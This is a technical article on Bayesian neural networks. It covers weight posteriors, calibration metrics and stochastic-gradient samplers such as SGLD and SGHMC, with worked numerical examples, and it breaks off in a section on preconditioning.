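# Bayesian neural networks trained with stochastic gradients: approximating the weight posterior and testing its calibration

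## Weight posteriors, averaged predictions and calibration

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single setting of them. To make a prediction, a user draws many settings from the distribution, runs the input through each resulting network and averages the outputs. David MacKay and Radford Neal developed the approach in the 1990s, as Gillis and Trappenberg recount in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026). It appeals mostly because its predicted probabilities can be better calibrated. An ordinary network is often more confident than its accuracy warrants, while a distribution over weights can reflect the many different networks that remain plausible when training data are limited.

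Nobody can compute the exact posterior over the weights for networks of useful size, so practical methods adapt ordinary training, which processes the data in small random batches. Welling and Teh's *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2011) started this line of work by turning such training into a way to sample weights from an approximate posterior.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

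Take a classifier with $K$ classes, say a network that sorts photographs into ten kinds of object. Its weights, collected in one long vector $w$, turn an input $x$ into $K$ numbers $f_1,\dots,f_K$ (the logits), and the softmax function turns those into probabilities:

$$p(y=k\mid x,w)=\frac{\exp f_k(x,w)}{\sum_{j}\exp f_j(x,w)}.$$

Ordinary training looks for one $w$ that gives high probability to the correct labels of the $N$ training examples, $D=\{(x_i,y_i)\}$. It usually minimises

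$$L(w)=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(y_i\mid x_i,w)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 ,$$

where the second term, weight decay, keeps the weights small.

The Bayesian treatment starts with a prior $p(w)$, a distribution over weights fixed before any data arrive. The usual choice gives every weight an independent normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\alpha^2$. The likelihood $p(D\mid w)=\prod_i p(y_i\mid x_i,w)$ is the probability that the network with weights $w$ assigns to all the training labels together. Bayes' rule combines the two into the weight posterior:

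$$p(w\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)},\qquad p(D)=\int p(D\mid w)\,p(w)\,dw .$$

Training with weight decay already searches for the maximum of a weight posterior. With a Gaussian prior of variance $\alpha^2$, the negative logarithm of the posterior is $-\sum_i\log p(y_i\mid x_i,w)+\lVert w\rVert^2/2\alpha^2$ plus a constant. Dividing by $N$ gives $L(w)$ with $\lambda=1/(N\alpha^2)$. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel, Roth and colleagues, 2020) states this equivalence for any prior. The image classifiers in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) had a prior variance of 1/5 and 40,960 training images, which corresponds to a weight-decay coefficient of about 0.00012.

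The point of highest density can represent a distribution poorly. In a space with a million dimensions, almost none of the probability is near that point, because the region around it has so little volume. For example, the normal prior has its highest density where all $d$ weights are zero, but a typical draw from it has length close to $\alpha\sqrt d$.

Predictions use the whole posterior. The Bayesian model average weights every network's prediction by its posterior probability, and in practice a finite number $S$ of sampled networks replaces the integral:

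$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid D)\,dw\;\approx\;\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}p(y\mid x,w^{(s)}),\qquad w^{(s)}\sim p(w\mid D).$$

### Why the posterior is hard to reach

The normalising term $p(D)$ is the integral of likelihood times prior over all possible weight vectors. For a neural network this integral has no closed form, and there are too many dimensions to compute it numerically. With a million weights, a grid with ten values per weight needs $10^{1{,}000{,}000}$ evaluations. In *Position*, Sommer and Rügamer (2026) name this as the key obstacle in large networks. Samplers don't need to compute $p(D)$, because it does not depend on $w$ and so drops out of the gradient of the log posterior. But they still have to find the regions where the probability is concentrated, which are awkwardly shaped.

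The weight posterior has an awkward shape partly because many of its peaks are duplicates. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's function unchanged. Weight settings that give the same outputs have the same likelihood, so if the prior also treats them alike, they have equal posterior density (*Connecting the Dots*, 2024). Rochussen (2024), in *Structured Partial Stochasticity in Bayesian Neural Networks*, notes that the number of identically shaped peaks grows factorially with the number of neurons. A small network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons has $(16!)^3$, or about $9\times10^{39}$, equivalent arrangements. Even in networks with two hidden neurons, the main peak appeared twice, in mirror image, when *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) plotted the output weights of 10,000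 checkpoints.

Reordering a network's hidden neurons gives copies with different weights but the same predictions, so the copies don't change an exact average. However, an approximation with a single peak can settle between them. Suppose two neurons have incoming weights $a$ and $b$ in one copy and $b$ and $a$ in the other. Halfway between the copies, both neurons have incoming weights $(a+b)/2$, and the network has in effect lost one of them. *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries* (2024) found that this kind of interpolation worsens both the predictions and the fit to the posterior.

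Other regions of the posterior contain networks that fit the training data about equally well but disagree on new inputs. It is unclear whether these regions are as isolated as the picture of separate peaks implies. Izmailov and colleagues ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampler that computes gradients on all the data and serves as the reference for accuracy. They plotted the posterior on the plane through three samples from one run, and the samples appeared to sit on three isolated peaks. But a single run is extremely unlikely to jump between isolated peaks, so routes of high density must connect them through dimensions that the plane leaves out. Predictions varied a good deal along those routes. Runs from different starting points still differed in some of their weights, so the connection was incomplete.

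### Minibatch gradients and their noise

Write $U(w)=-\log p(D\mid w)-\log p(w)$ for the negative log posterior without its constant. The gradient of $U$ tells a sampler or an optimiser which way to move, and it contains one term for each training example. Computing all $N$ terms at every step is expensive. Stochastic gradient methods draw a minibatch of $B$ examples and scale their contribution up:

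$$\nabla\tilde U(w)=-\frac{N}{B}\sum_{i\in\text{batch}}\nabla\log p(y_i\mid x_i,w)-\nabla\log p(w).$$

The minibatch gradient $\nabla\tilde U$, averaged over all possible minibatches, equals the full gradient. Any one minibatch gives a gradient that differs from it by a random amount, called the gradient noise. Welling and Teh give the variance of this noise as roughly $N^2/B$ times the variance of the gradient across examples. With $N=50{,}000$ training examples and minibatches of $B=100$, if the gradients for some weight have a standard deviation of 0.01 across examples, the noise in that weight's component of $\nabla\tilde U$ has a standard deviation of 50. Making the minibatch four times larger only halves this standard deviation.

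Far from a peak of the posterior, the true gradient is larger than the noise. Near a peak, the true gradient shrinks toward zero but gradients still vary between examples, so the noise dominates. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, model this noise as normally distributed because it sums many independent contributions. An optimiser can deal with the noise by taking smaller and smaller steps. Sampling is more delicate, because a sampler needs a specific amount of randomness to reproduce the posterior, and gradient noise adds an extra amount that depends on the batch size.

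### What averaging does to confidence

A classifier can be unsure for two reasons. Its uncertainty is aleatoric when the input is ambiguous however much training data there is, as with a blurred photograph that could show a cat or a dog. It is epistemic when the training data included nothing similar to the input, so that several equally good networks disagree. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, compare the first case to several doctors who each say they cannot make a diagnosis, and the second to several doctors who each give a firm diagnosis that contradicts the others.

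Suppose a posterior sample contains ten networks and the input belongs to class A or class B. Seven networks give A a probability of 0.99 and three give it 0.01. The model average is

$$\frac{7\times0.99+3\times0.01}{10}=0.696 .$$

Although every member is nearly certain, their average is not. If A is correct for about 70% of the inputs that split the networks this way, the average is well calibrated even though none of its members is. On such inputs, a network that always gives A a probability of 0.99 has an expected log loss of 1.39, against 0.61 for the average. Izmailov and colleagues suspect that real posteriors behave like this. For some test images, they saw the probability of the true label swing between nearly 1 and nearly 0 as the sampler moved.

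Entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, separates the two kinds of uncertainty. The entropy of the average prediction equals the average entropy of the members plus a remainder that measures their disagreement. In the example, the total is 0.614 nats, with 0.056 from the members' average entropy and 0.558 from their disagreement. Ten networks that all predicted 0.696 would produce the same average with no disagreement. Gillis and Trappenberg caution that the split is a modelling convention. Heiss and colleagues illustrate this with a model that uses price and floor area to predict whether a house will sell within a month. The data contain a lot of noise that seems irreducible, but much of it disappears when location is added as an input.

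The top-class probability of an averaged prediction is never higher than the average of the members' top-class probabilities, so averaging either lowers confidence or leaves it unchanged. This helps when the members are overconfident, but if they are already calibrated and averaging improves accuracy, the averaged prediction is underconfident. Heiss and colleagues point out that Bayes' rule guarantees calibration only if the prior is the true one. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026), a study of networks that infer the parameters of scientific simulators, shows that with a normal prior on the weights, the model average can be miscalibrated before any data are observed. It argues that a small dataset cannot be expected to correct this.

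### Measuring calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies: among predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80% should be right. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $n$ test predictions into bins by confidence, meaning the probability of the top class, and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_m-\mathrm{conf}_m\bigr| .$$

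Suppose a model makes 100 predictions, 60 with confidence 0.90 and accuracy 0.80, and 40 with confidence 0.60 and accuracy 0.65. If each group has its own bin, the expected calibration error (ECE) is $0.6\times0.10+0.4\times0.05=0.08$. With all 100 in one bin, the mean confidence is 0.78 and the accuracy is 0.74, so the ECE drops to 0.04 because overconfidence in one group partly cancels underconfidence in the other. Changing the number of bins can also reverse a comparison between models. In *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared checkpoints of one image-classifier architecture and found that the relation between calibration error and predictive quality flipped between 5 bins and 2,000.

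Two other scores work on each prediction separately, with no bins. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of $-\log p(y_i\mid x_i)$ over the test examples. With its sign reversed it becomes the log predictive density, which papers abbreviate LPPD or ELPD. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the outcome,

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(p(y=k\mid x_i)-\mathbb 1[y_i=k]\bigr)^2 ,$$

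in the form that *Calibrate* (2022) gives. They differ mainly on confident mistakes. In a two-class problem, a wrong prediction made with confidence 0.9 costs 2.30 in NLL and 1.62 in Brier score. At confidence 0.999 the costs are 6.91 and 2.00. The Brier score cannot go higher than 2, while NLL has no ceiling.

ECE is easy to game. A predictor that ignores its input and always reports the class frequencies is perfectly calibrated, as *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* (2020) notes, and useless for telling one input from another. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, built a version that is harder to spot. They took a pretrained image classifier, measured its accuracy on 10,000 held-out images, and then attached that one number to every prediction as its confidence. The predicted classes stayed the same, and so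 did the accuracy. For comparison they also tried temperature scaling, which divides the logits by one number fitted on held-out data. The results on 40,000 test images were:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 85.1% | 0.094 | 0.65 | 0.227 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.1% | 0.026 | 0.57 | 0.220 |
| Same confidence for every image | 85.1% | 0.002 | 1.45 | 0.275 |

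By accuracy and ECE alone, the trick wins easily. NLL more than doubles.

A forecaster who reports the true probabilities can have a higher expected calibration error (ECE) than one who doesn't, even if the second isn't trying to game the metric. Lu and colleagues imagine $n$ yes-or-no cases whose true probabilities are $1/n, 2/n,\dots,1$. If a forecaster reports exactly these values, each of $m$ bins holds only about $n/m$ cases, and chance alone produces a measured error of order $\sqrt{m/n}$. A forecaster who always reports 1/2 puts all the cases in one bin and gets an error of order $1/\sqrt n$. With 10,000 cases and 100 bins, the truthful forecaster's error is about ten times larger.

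NLL resists this because it is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is lowest only when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. If the truth is $q$ and the report is $p$, the expected NLL is

$$-\sum_k q_k\log p_k=-\sum_k q_k\log q_k+\sum_k q_k\log\frac{q_k}{p_k}.$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the reported probabilities. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when $p=q$ and positive otherwise. The Brier score is also strictly proper. On ten equally common classes, a predictor that always reports the class frequencies has an ECE of zero and an NLL of 2.30. A classifier that is right 90% of the time, gives its top class 0.9 and spreads the rest evenly also has an ECE of zero, but its NLL is 0.54. NLL depends on both accuracy and calibration, so a lower value alone is not enough to tell which improved. Chidambaram and Ge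 recommend reporting ECE alongside NLL, which gives a separate measure of calibration.

The remaining measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), measures how well a model's uncertainty flags inputs unlike its training data. It is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input receives a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Because AUROC depends only on how the scores are ranked, halving every score leaves it unchanged, and a model with badly calibrated probabilities can still do well.

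### Closeness to the posterior and quality of prediction

All of these scores compare predictions with outcomes, so they do not measure how closely a method approximates the weight posterior. Izmailov and colleagues wrote in 2021 that, to their knowledge, nobody had directly tested the popular approximations against the true posterior on practical architectures and datasets, although many did well on benchmarks. They proposed two measures that compare a method's predictions with those of a reference sampler. Agreement is the share of test inputs on which both predict the same class. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities, averaged over test inputs.

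A method can predict well without approximating the posterior well, and an accurate approximation may not predict well. Deep ensembles, which average several networks trained independently from different random starts, predict well, yet Sommer and Rügamer regard them as a valid approximation to the posterior only in special cases. Wenzel and colleagues found that their networks predicted better when they sharpened the posterior with a temperature below 1, which departs from Bayes' rule. They questioned the value of more accurate approximations if the true posterior predicts poorly. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) found that the inference method and the temperature had a much larger influence on predictions than the choice among simple priors.

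An approximation can differ substantially from the exact model average and still be better calibrated. Suppose that, for a group of inputs, the exact average gives class A a probability of 0.9 and a low-compute approximation gives it 0.7. The two agree on the top class, but their total variation distance is 0.2, so the approximation is clearly inaccurate. If A is correct 70% of the time, however, the approximation is calibrated on these inputs and has a lower expected NLL than the exact average, 0.61 against 0.76.

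## Sampling weights with minibatch gradients, 1992–2020

Radford Neal presented a method for sampling the weights of small networks in *Bayesian learning via stochastic dynamics* at a conference in 1992, and developed it in a 1995 doctoral thesis. It is a Markov chain Monte Carlo method, meaning that it generates each weight setting from the one before, in such a way that the long-run distribution of the settings is the posterior. Every step needed the gradient of $U$ on all the training data, which limited the method to small problems. As late as 2011, Welling and Teh knew of no Markov chain Monte Carlo method that avoided this requirement.

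Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Welling and Teh proposed in 2011, needs only a minibatch of data at each step. *Control Variates for Stochastic Gradient MCMC* (2017) credits an earlier version to Lamberton and Pagès in 2002, but Welling and Teh's paper made the method popular. SGLD became the first of a family of samplers called stochastic gradient Markov chain Monte Carlo (SG-MCMC).

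### From Langevin dynamics to SGLD

Langevin dynamics comes from physics. A particle drifts downhill on the surface $U(w)$ while random kicks push it about:

$$dw=-\tfrac12\nabla U(w)\,dt+dW ,$$

where $dW$ is normal noise with variance $dt$. In one dimension, the net flow of probability past a point is $-\tfrac12U'(w)\,p(w)-\tfrac12p'(w)$. The drift carries probability downhill, and the noise carries it from crowded places to emptier ones. If $p$ is proportional to $e^{-U}$, then $p'=-U'p$ and the two flows cancel everywhere, so the distribution stays as it is. Since $U$ is the negative log posterior up to a constant, that distribution is the posterior.

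A computer has to take finite steps. With step size $\epsilon$, the update is

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\frac{\epsilon}{2}\nabla U(w_t)+\xi_t,\qquad \xi_t\sim N(0,\epsilon).$$

SGLD replaces the full gradient $\nabla U$ with the minibatch gradient $\nabla\tilde U$ and changes nothing else. Without the noise term $\xi_t$, the update would be stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with weight decay.

Each SGLD step therefore contains two kinds of noise. The injected noise $\xi_t$ has variance $\epsilon$, the amount Langevin dynamics requires. The gradient noise has variance $V$ and is multiplied by $\epsilon/2$, so it adds an unwanted variance of $\epsilon^2V/4$. The ratio of unwanted to required variance is $\epsilon V/4$, which shrinks in proportion to the step size, so with small enough steps the update closely approximates Langevin dynamics.

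Welling and Teh let the step sizes shrink towards zero under the two conditions that already governed stochastic optimisation:

$$\sum_t\epsilon_t=\infty,\qquad \sum_t\epsilon_t^2<\infty .$$

The first condition lets the chain travel as far as it needs to reach the posterior. If $V$ stays bounded, the second condition keeps the total variance added by gradient noise finite, while the variance added by injected noise grows without limit. Schedules of the form $\epsilon_t=a(b+t)^{-\gamma}$ with $0.5<\gamma\le1$ satisfy both conditions. Early in such a run, the gradient noise dominates and SGLD behaves like an optimiser. Later, the injected noise dominates and the same update rule draws samples.

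Welling and Teh also justified dropping the accept-or-reject step by shrinking the steps. Finite steps distort Langevin dynamics, and samplers normally correct this with a Metropolis–Hastings test, which compares the posterior density before and after a move and rejects some moves. The test needs the likelihood of the whole dataset, so it would remove the computational advantage of minibatches. As $\epsilon$ falls, the distortion shrinks and the test would reject almost nothing. Welling and Teh checked this on a small problem with step sizes from $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-8}$, and the rejection rate fell towards zero.

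As the step size shrinks, the chain moves more slowly. Late samples are nearly identical, so Welling and Teh weight each sample by its step size when they average. Even with this weighting, the error shrinks at best like $n^{-1/3}$ after $n$ steps, according to theory summarised in *The promises and pitfalls of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Brosse, Moulines and Durmus, 2018). Halving the error takes eight times as many steps, compared with four times as many for independent samples.

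None of the three models in the 2011 experiments was a neural network. On a two-parameter mixture model with 100 data points, SGLD accurately reproduced a posterior with two peaks, using one example per step and 10,000 passes through the data. On brain recordings from ten channels, SGLD took 800 seconds to draw 500,000 samples, while full-data Langevin dynamics with the accept-or-reject step took 9,000 seconds to draw 100,000. The two sets of samples looked very similar when plotted two weights at a time. On artificial data with a more complicated posterior, the samplers gave very different variances for some components.

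### The mean of 1,000 points

Estimating a single unknown, the mean $w$ of $N=1{,}000$ observations with variance 1, shows how large the errors are. Under a flat prior, the posterior is normal and centred on the sample average, with precision (one over the variance) $\lambda=1{,}000$ and standard deviation 0.032. With minibatches of 10 drawn at random with replacement, the gradient-noise variance is $V=1{,}000^2/10=100{,}000$.

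Let $d_t$ be the distance of the chain from the centre. One SGLD step gives

$$d_{t+1}=\Bigl(1-\frac{\epsilon\lambda}{2}\Bigr)d_t+\text{noise of variance }\;\epsilon+\frac{\epsilon^2V}{4}.$$

In the long run, the variance lost through shrinkage equals the variance gained from noise. Solving for the variance at which they balance gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(w)=\frac{1+\epsilon V/4}{\lambda\,(1-\epsilon\lambda/4)} .$$

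The correct value is $1/\lambda$. Gradient noise causes the error in the numerator, and taking finite steps causes the error in the bracket in the denominator. The starting point's influence shrinks by a factor of $1-\epsilon\lambda/2$ per step, so it falls to about a third after $2/(\epsilon\lambda)$ steps.

| Sampler | Step size $\epsilon$ | Variance relative to posterior | Steps until the start fades | Example gradients in that time |
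|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGLD, batch 10 | $10^{-4}$ | 3.59 | 20 | 200 |
| SGLD, batch 10 | $10^{-5}$ | 1.25 | 200 | 2,000 |
| SGLD, batch 10 | $10^{-6}$ | 1.03 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Langevin, all data | $10^{-4}$ | 1.03 | 20 | 20,000 |

At $\epsilon=10^{-4}$, SGLD moves quickly but samples from a distribution 3.6 times too wide. At $10^{-6}$, its variance is only 2.5% too large, but it needs 2,000 steps to move away from its starting point. Full-data Langevin dynamics reaches the same accuracy with steps a hundred times larger, but each step takes a hundred times as much computation, so minibatches save no computation here if the goal is an accurate posterior.

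Welling and Teh anticipated this. They recommend collecting samples only once $\epsilon V/4$ is far below 1, and calculate that a chain then needs on the order of $N/B$ steps to cross the posterior, or one pass through the dataset. They conclude that the method is "not a silver bullet". It is convenient because a single update rule first optimises and then samples. The first row of the table may look attractive when speed matters more than accuracy. Rajpal, Leimkuhler and Jiang (2025), in *Adaptive Stepsizing for Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics in Bayesian Neural Networks*, note that practitioners often keep the step size fixed.

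### Constant steps and large datasets

Brosse and colleagues studied SGLD with a fixed step size inversely proportional to $N$, as was common in practice. Their theorems assume that $U$ has a single minimum and curves upwards everywhere, which a neural network's does not. Under those assumptions, the posterior's variance shrinks in proportion to $1/N$ as the dataset grows, but the distribution that SGLD samples does not narrow with it.

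The 1,000-point example shows why when $N$ is raised to 100,000, with the batch size kept at 10 and the step size cut to $10^{-6}$ to match. The posterior variance is then 0.00001, but SGLD's variance is 0.00257, about 257 times too large. SGD with the same step size and no injected noise has a variance of 0.00256. The injected noise therefore adds almost nothing, and the sampler is effectively an optimiser fluctuating around the minimum.

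In logistic regression experiments on simulated datasets of $N = 100$ to $100{,}000$ points, the distance between the average of the full-data Langevin samples and the posterior's peak shrank in proportion to $1/N$, while the averages from SGLD and SGD stopped getting closer to the peak. On a real dataset of forest cover types, the variance of the gradient noise grew like $N^2$, and SGLD and SGD had nearly the same test NLL for large $N$.

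Smaller steps or larger batches can fix the scaling. If the step size shrinks like $N^{-\beta}$ and the batch size grows like $N^{\alpha}$, Brosse and colleagues find that $\alpha+\beta$ should equal 2, so with a fixed batch size the step size has to shrink like $1/N^2$. The computation needed to reach a given accuracy grows in proportion to $N$, as it does with full gradients.

A better remedy is to make the gradient less noisy. The control-variate method first runs an optimiser to find a point $\hat w$ near the peak and computes the full gradient there once. Afterwards each minibatch estimates only the change in the gradient since $\hat w$:

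$$\nabla\tilde U_{\mathrm{cv}}(w)=\nabla U(\hat w)+\frac{N}{B}\sum_{i\in\text{batch}}\bigl[\nabla U_i(w)-\nabla U_i(\hat w)\bigr],$$

where $U_i$ is the contribution of example $i$ (the prior's change, omitted here, needs no sampling). If $w$ is close to $\hat w$, each bracket is small and so is its variation between examples. In the 1,000-point problem, every bracket equals $w-\hat w$ exactly. The noise disappears, and steps of $10^{-4}$ with 10 examples give the 2.6% error that previously required all 1,000.

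That problem is easier than most because the curvature is the same for every point. In general some noise remains, but it shrinks with the distance from $\hat w$. Brosse and colleagues show that the computation needed for an accurate sample then stops growing with $N$, apart from the initial search for $\hat w$. On the forest data, the variance of the control-variate gradient grew like $N$ instead of $N^2$, and the sampler had a better test NLL than SGLD for large $N$. *Tuning Stochastic Gradient Algorithms for Statistical Inference via Large-Sample Asymptotics* (2022) likewise shows that minibatch noise drops out of the large-sample limit with control variates. *Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning* (2024) describes SGD as a common way to find the reference point.

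This remedy helps less in deep networks. Their posteriors have many peaks, and a chain that moves away from $\hat w$ loses the benefit. Storing each example's reference gradient is impractical, since a million weights and 50,000 examples would require 200 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Recomputing the gradients at $\hat w$ instead roughly doubles the computation per step. Variants that keep updating the reference point exist for posteriors with several peaks, but when Brosse and colleagues wrote, the detailed distance bounds covered only the single-peaked case.

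A biased chain may still predict well. *Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning* attributes SGLD's better predictive accuracy than SGD's to averaging over a region around the point where SGD would stop. An average over a region of roughly the right size may be useful even when its variance is wrong.

### Momentum and friction

SGLD explores by random walk, which is slow when the posterior is long and narrow. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which physicists introduced in 1987, gives the weights a momentum $r$ so that they travel a long way in one direction before the sampler draws a new momentum. Chen, Fox and Guestrin (2014) asked in *Stochastic Gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* whether HMC could use minibatch gradients.

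Hamiltonian Monte Carlo fails to sample the posterior correctly if minibatch gradients simply replace full gradients. Chen and colleagues explain why with a hockey puck sliding on uneven ice, where the height of the surface is $U$. Without friction, the puck's total energy $U(w)+\tfrac12\lVert r\rVert^2$ stays constant. Gradient noise acts like random gusts of wind, which add energy on average. With no friction to remove that energy, the puck drifts further up the slopes. Chen and colleagues proved that the noise continually increases the entropy of the distribution, so the posterior is no longer stationary, even without error from finite steps.

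Their solution was friction, as if the puck had moved from ice to asphalt. In a form close to SGD with momentum, the update is

$$v\leftarrow(1-a)\,v-\ell\,\nabla\tilde U(w)+N\bigl(0,\;2(a-\hat b)\,\ell\bigr),\qquad w\leftarrow w+v .$$

Here $v$ is the velocity, $\ell$ the learning rate, $a$ the friction and $1-a$ the usual momentum coefficient. Friction removes energy at a rate proportional to $a$, and the injected noise restores the amount needed to sample from the posterior. The gradient noise already contributes $\ell V/2$, which $\hat b$ estimates. This method is stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (SGHMC), which reduces to SGLD when friction is very large.

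On the 1,000-point problem with $\ell=5\times10^{-6}$ and no friction, each step increases the chain's variance by about a quarter of the posterior variance. After 400 steps the chain's variance is about 100 times too large and still growing. With $a=0.1$ and $\hat b=0$, it settles at $1+\ell V/(2a)=3.5$ times the correct value, so friction stops the growth but leaves the bias that SGLD also has. Shrinking $\ell$ enough to reduce the bias to 2.5% gives the chain a 2,000-step memory again.

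Estimating the gradient noise gives much better results. At $\ell=2\times10^{-6}$, the gradient noise equals the noise that friction of 0.1 requires, so no noise is injected. The variance is then correct to within 0.1%, and the effect of the starting point fades in about 40 steps. Plain SGD with momentum would therefore sample this posterior if the learning rate were set from a known $V$.

For a network, $V$ is a matrix with one row and one column per weight, and it changes as the weights move. According to Chen and colleagues, the computation needed to use the full matrix grows with the cube of the number of weights at each step, so in practice they keep only its diagonal. The simplest choice, $\hat b=0$, relies on small steps.

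Simulations confirmed the benefit of friction. On a one-dimensional posterior with two peaks, SGHMC came close to the true distribution without an accept-or-reject step, while the frictionless version was badly wrong unless that step was added. On a two-dimensional normal distribution with correlation 0.9, SGHMC estimated the covariance more accurately than SGLD, and its samples were much less correlated with each other. In a test with a network of 100 hidden units, trained for 800 passes on the MNIST set of handwritten digits, SGHMC reached a low test error much faster than SGLD, and both samplers finished ahead of SGD with and without momentum. On a film-recommendation task, both samplers had a root-mean-square error of 0.841, against 0.854 for SGD. The MNIST and film experiments measured prediction error, not calibration or distance from the posterior.

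Wenzel and colleagues later derived the exact correspondence between the sampler's settings and those of SGD with momentum, which is the same algorithm without the injected noise. For $N$ training examples, a learning rate $\ell_0$ on the average loss and a momentum coefficient $\beta$ correspond to a time step of $\sqrt{\ell_0/N}$ and a friction of $(1-\beta)\sqrt{N/\ell_0}$. For example, a learning rate of 0.1, a momentum coefficient of 0.9 and 50,000 examples give a time step of 0.0014 and a friction of 71.

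Betancourt (2015), in *The Fundamental Incompatibility of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and Data Subsampling*, argued that adding friction sacrifices the efficiency that makes HMC useful. HMC is efficient in many dimensions because its long trajectories follow the region where the probability lies, and because users can keep its error small by shrinking the step size. Minibatches introduce an error that a smaller step size does not reduce. If the sampler uses one minibatch of 10 points for a whole trajectory in the 1,000-point problem, the trajectory circles the average of those 10 points, which typically lies ten posterior standard deviations from the average of all 1,000.

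Drawing a new minibatch at each step lets the errors partly cancel, but they cancel fully only if every minibatch is used equally often. Betancourt showed that a symmetric sweep, forwards and then backwards through all the minibatches, eliminates the bias, but it uses all the data and so saves no computation. Betancourt also combined many copies of a one-dimensional problem, with 500 data points per copy and minibatches of 20. As the number of dimensions grew, adjusting the step size kept the acceptance rate steady with full gradients, but the rate collapsed with minibatches, even though the subsampled runs took steps five times smaller to equalise the computation.

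The bias from minibatch gradients is small if the data are so redundant that every minibatch carries nearly the same information as the whole dataset. Betancourt saw little hope for minibatch sampling when data are sparse relative to the complexity of the model, and many neural networks have more weights than training examples. *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with Energy Conserving Subsampling* (2017) also argues that naive subsampling is harmful, but that subsampling and HMC can be combined. Its sampler alternates between choosing a subset of the data, by a method that accounts for the randomness of the choice, and running HMC on that subset with an accept-or-reject test. The trajectory and the test use the same subset, so the sampler approximately conserves energy. SGHMC has no such test, and Chen and colleagues note that it cannot have one because the probability of the reverse move cannot be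 computed.

### A general recipe

By 2015 every new sampler came with its own proof that it left the posterior unchanged. Ma, Chen and Fox (2015), in *A Complete Recipe for Stochastic Gradient MCMC*, replaced these with one construction. Let $z$ contain the weights and any extra variables, such as momentum, and let $H(z)$ be the total energy. Choose a matrix $D(z)$ that sets the amount of random noise and has no negative eigenvalues, and a matrix $Q(z)$ that equals minus its own transpose. Then run

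$$dz=\bigl[-(D+Q)\nabla H+\Gamma\bigr]dt+\sqrt{2D}\,dW,\qquad \Gamma_i=\sum_j\frac{\partial}{\partial z_j}\bigl(D_{ij}+Q_{ij}\bigr).$$

Any such choice keeps $e^{-H}$ stationary, because the probability density $p$ changes at the rate $\nabla\cdot\bigl([D+Q](p\nabla H+\nabla p)\bigr)$, and $p\nabla H+\nabla p$ is zero when $p=e^{-H}$. Ma and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions, every continuous process with this stationary distribution has this form.

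| Sampler | Variables | Noise matrix $D$ | Matrix $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGLD | weights | constant | zero |
| Riemannian SGLD | weights | changes with the weights | zero |
| HMC | weights, momentum | zero | swaps energy between weights and momentum |
| SGHMC | weights, momentum | friction, on the momentum only | as in HMC |
| Stochastic gradient Nosé–Hoover thermostat | weights, momentum, friction | constant, on the momentum only | changes with the momentum |

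The recipe can also be used to identify incorrect samplers. The frictionless version of stochastic gradient HMC has noise on the momentum but lacks the matching $D\nabla H$ term, so it doesn't fit the recipe's form. Adding the term produces the friction that Chen and colleagues had found by physical reasoning. Ma and colleagues also wrote down a plausible-looking sampler whose friction varied with the weights. It didn't fit the form either, and in simulations it failed to converge to the right distribution.

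The thermostat in the last row adjusts friction automatically to compensate for unknown gradient noise. Friction rises when the average kinetic energy per weight is too high and falls when it is too low. This removes the need to estimate $V$ in advance, but a single friction value cannot match noise that differs from weight to weight.

The guarantee holds for continuous time and exact gradients. With minibatches and finite steps, the recipe's samplers have the same two errors as SGLD. Ma and colleagues suggest subtracting an estimate of the gradient noise from the injected noise, as SGHMC does with $\hat b$. *Stochastic gradient Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2019), a review, notes that the choice of $D$ and $Q$ changes how fast a sampler converges. The recipe does not include a way to choose them for a neural network.

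### Preconditioning and the term left out

The steepest direction of the posterior limits the step size for every weight. If one weight has posterior precision 1,000 and another has precision 10, then at $\epsilon=10^{-4}$ the effect of the starting point fades in 20 steps for the first and 2,000 for the second. A preconditioner gives each weight its own step size by multiplying both the gradient and the variance of the injected noise by a matrix $G$. Welling and Teh had already included a constant $G$ in 2011.

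For neural networks, Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics for Deep Neural Networks*, took $G$ from RMSprop, a popular optimiser. It keeps a running average $s$ of each weight's squared gradient $\bar g^2$:

$$s\leftarrow\rho\,s+(1-\rho)\,\bar g^{2},\qquad G=\frac{1}{10^{-5}+\sqrt{s}},\qquad \rho=0.99 .$$

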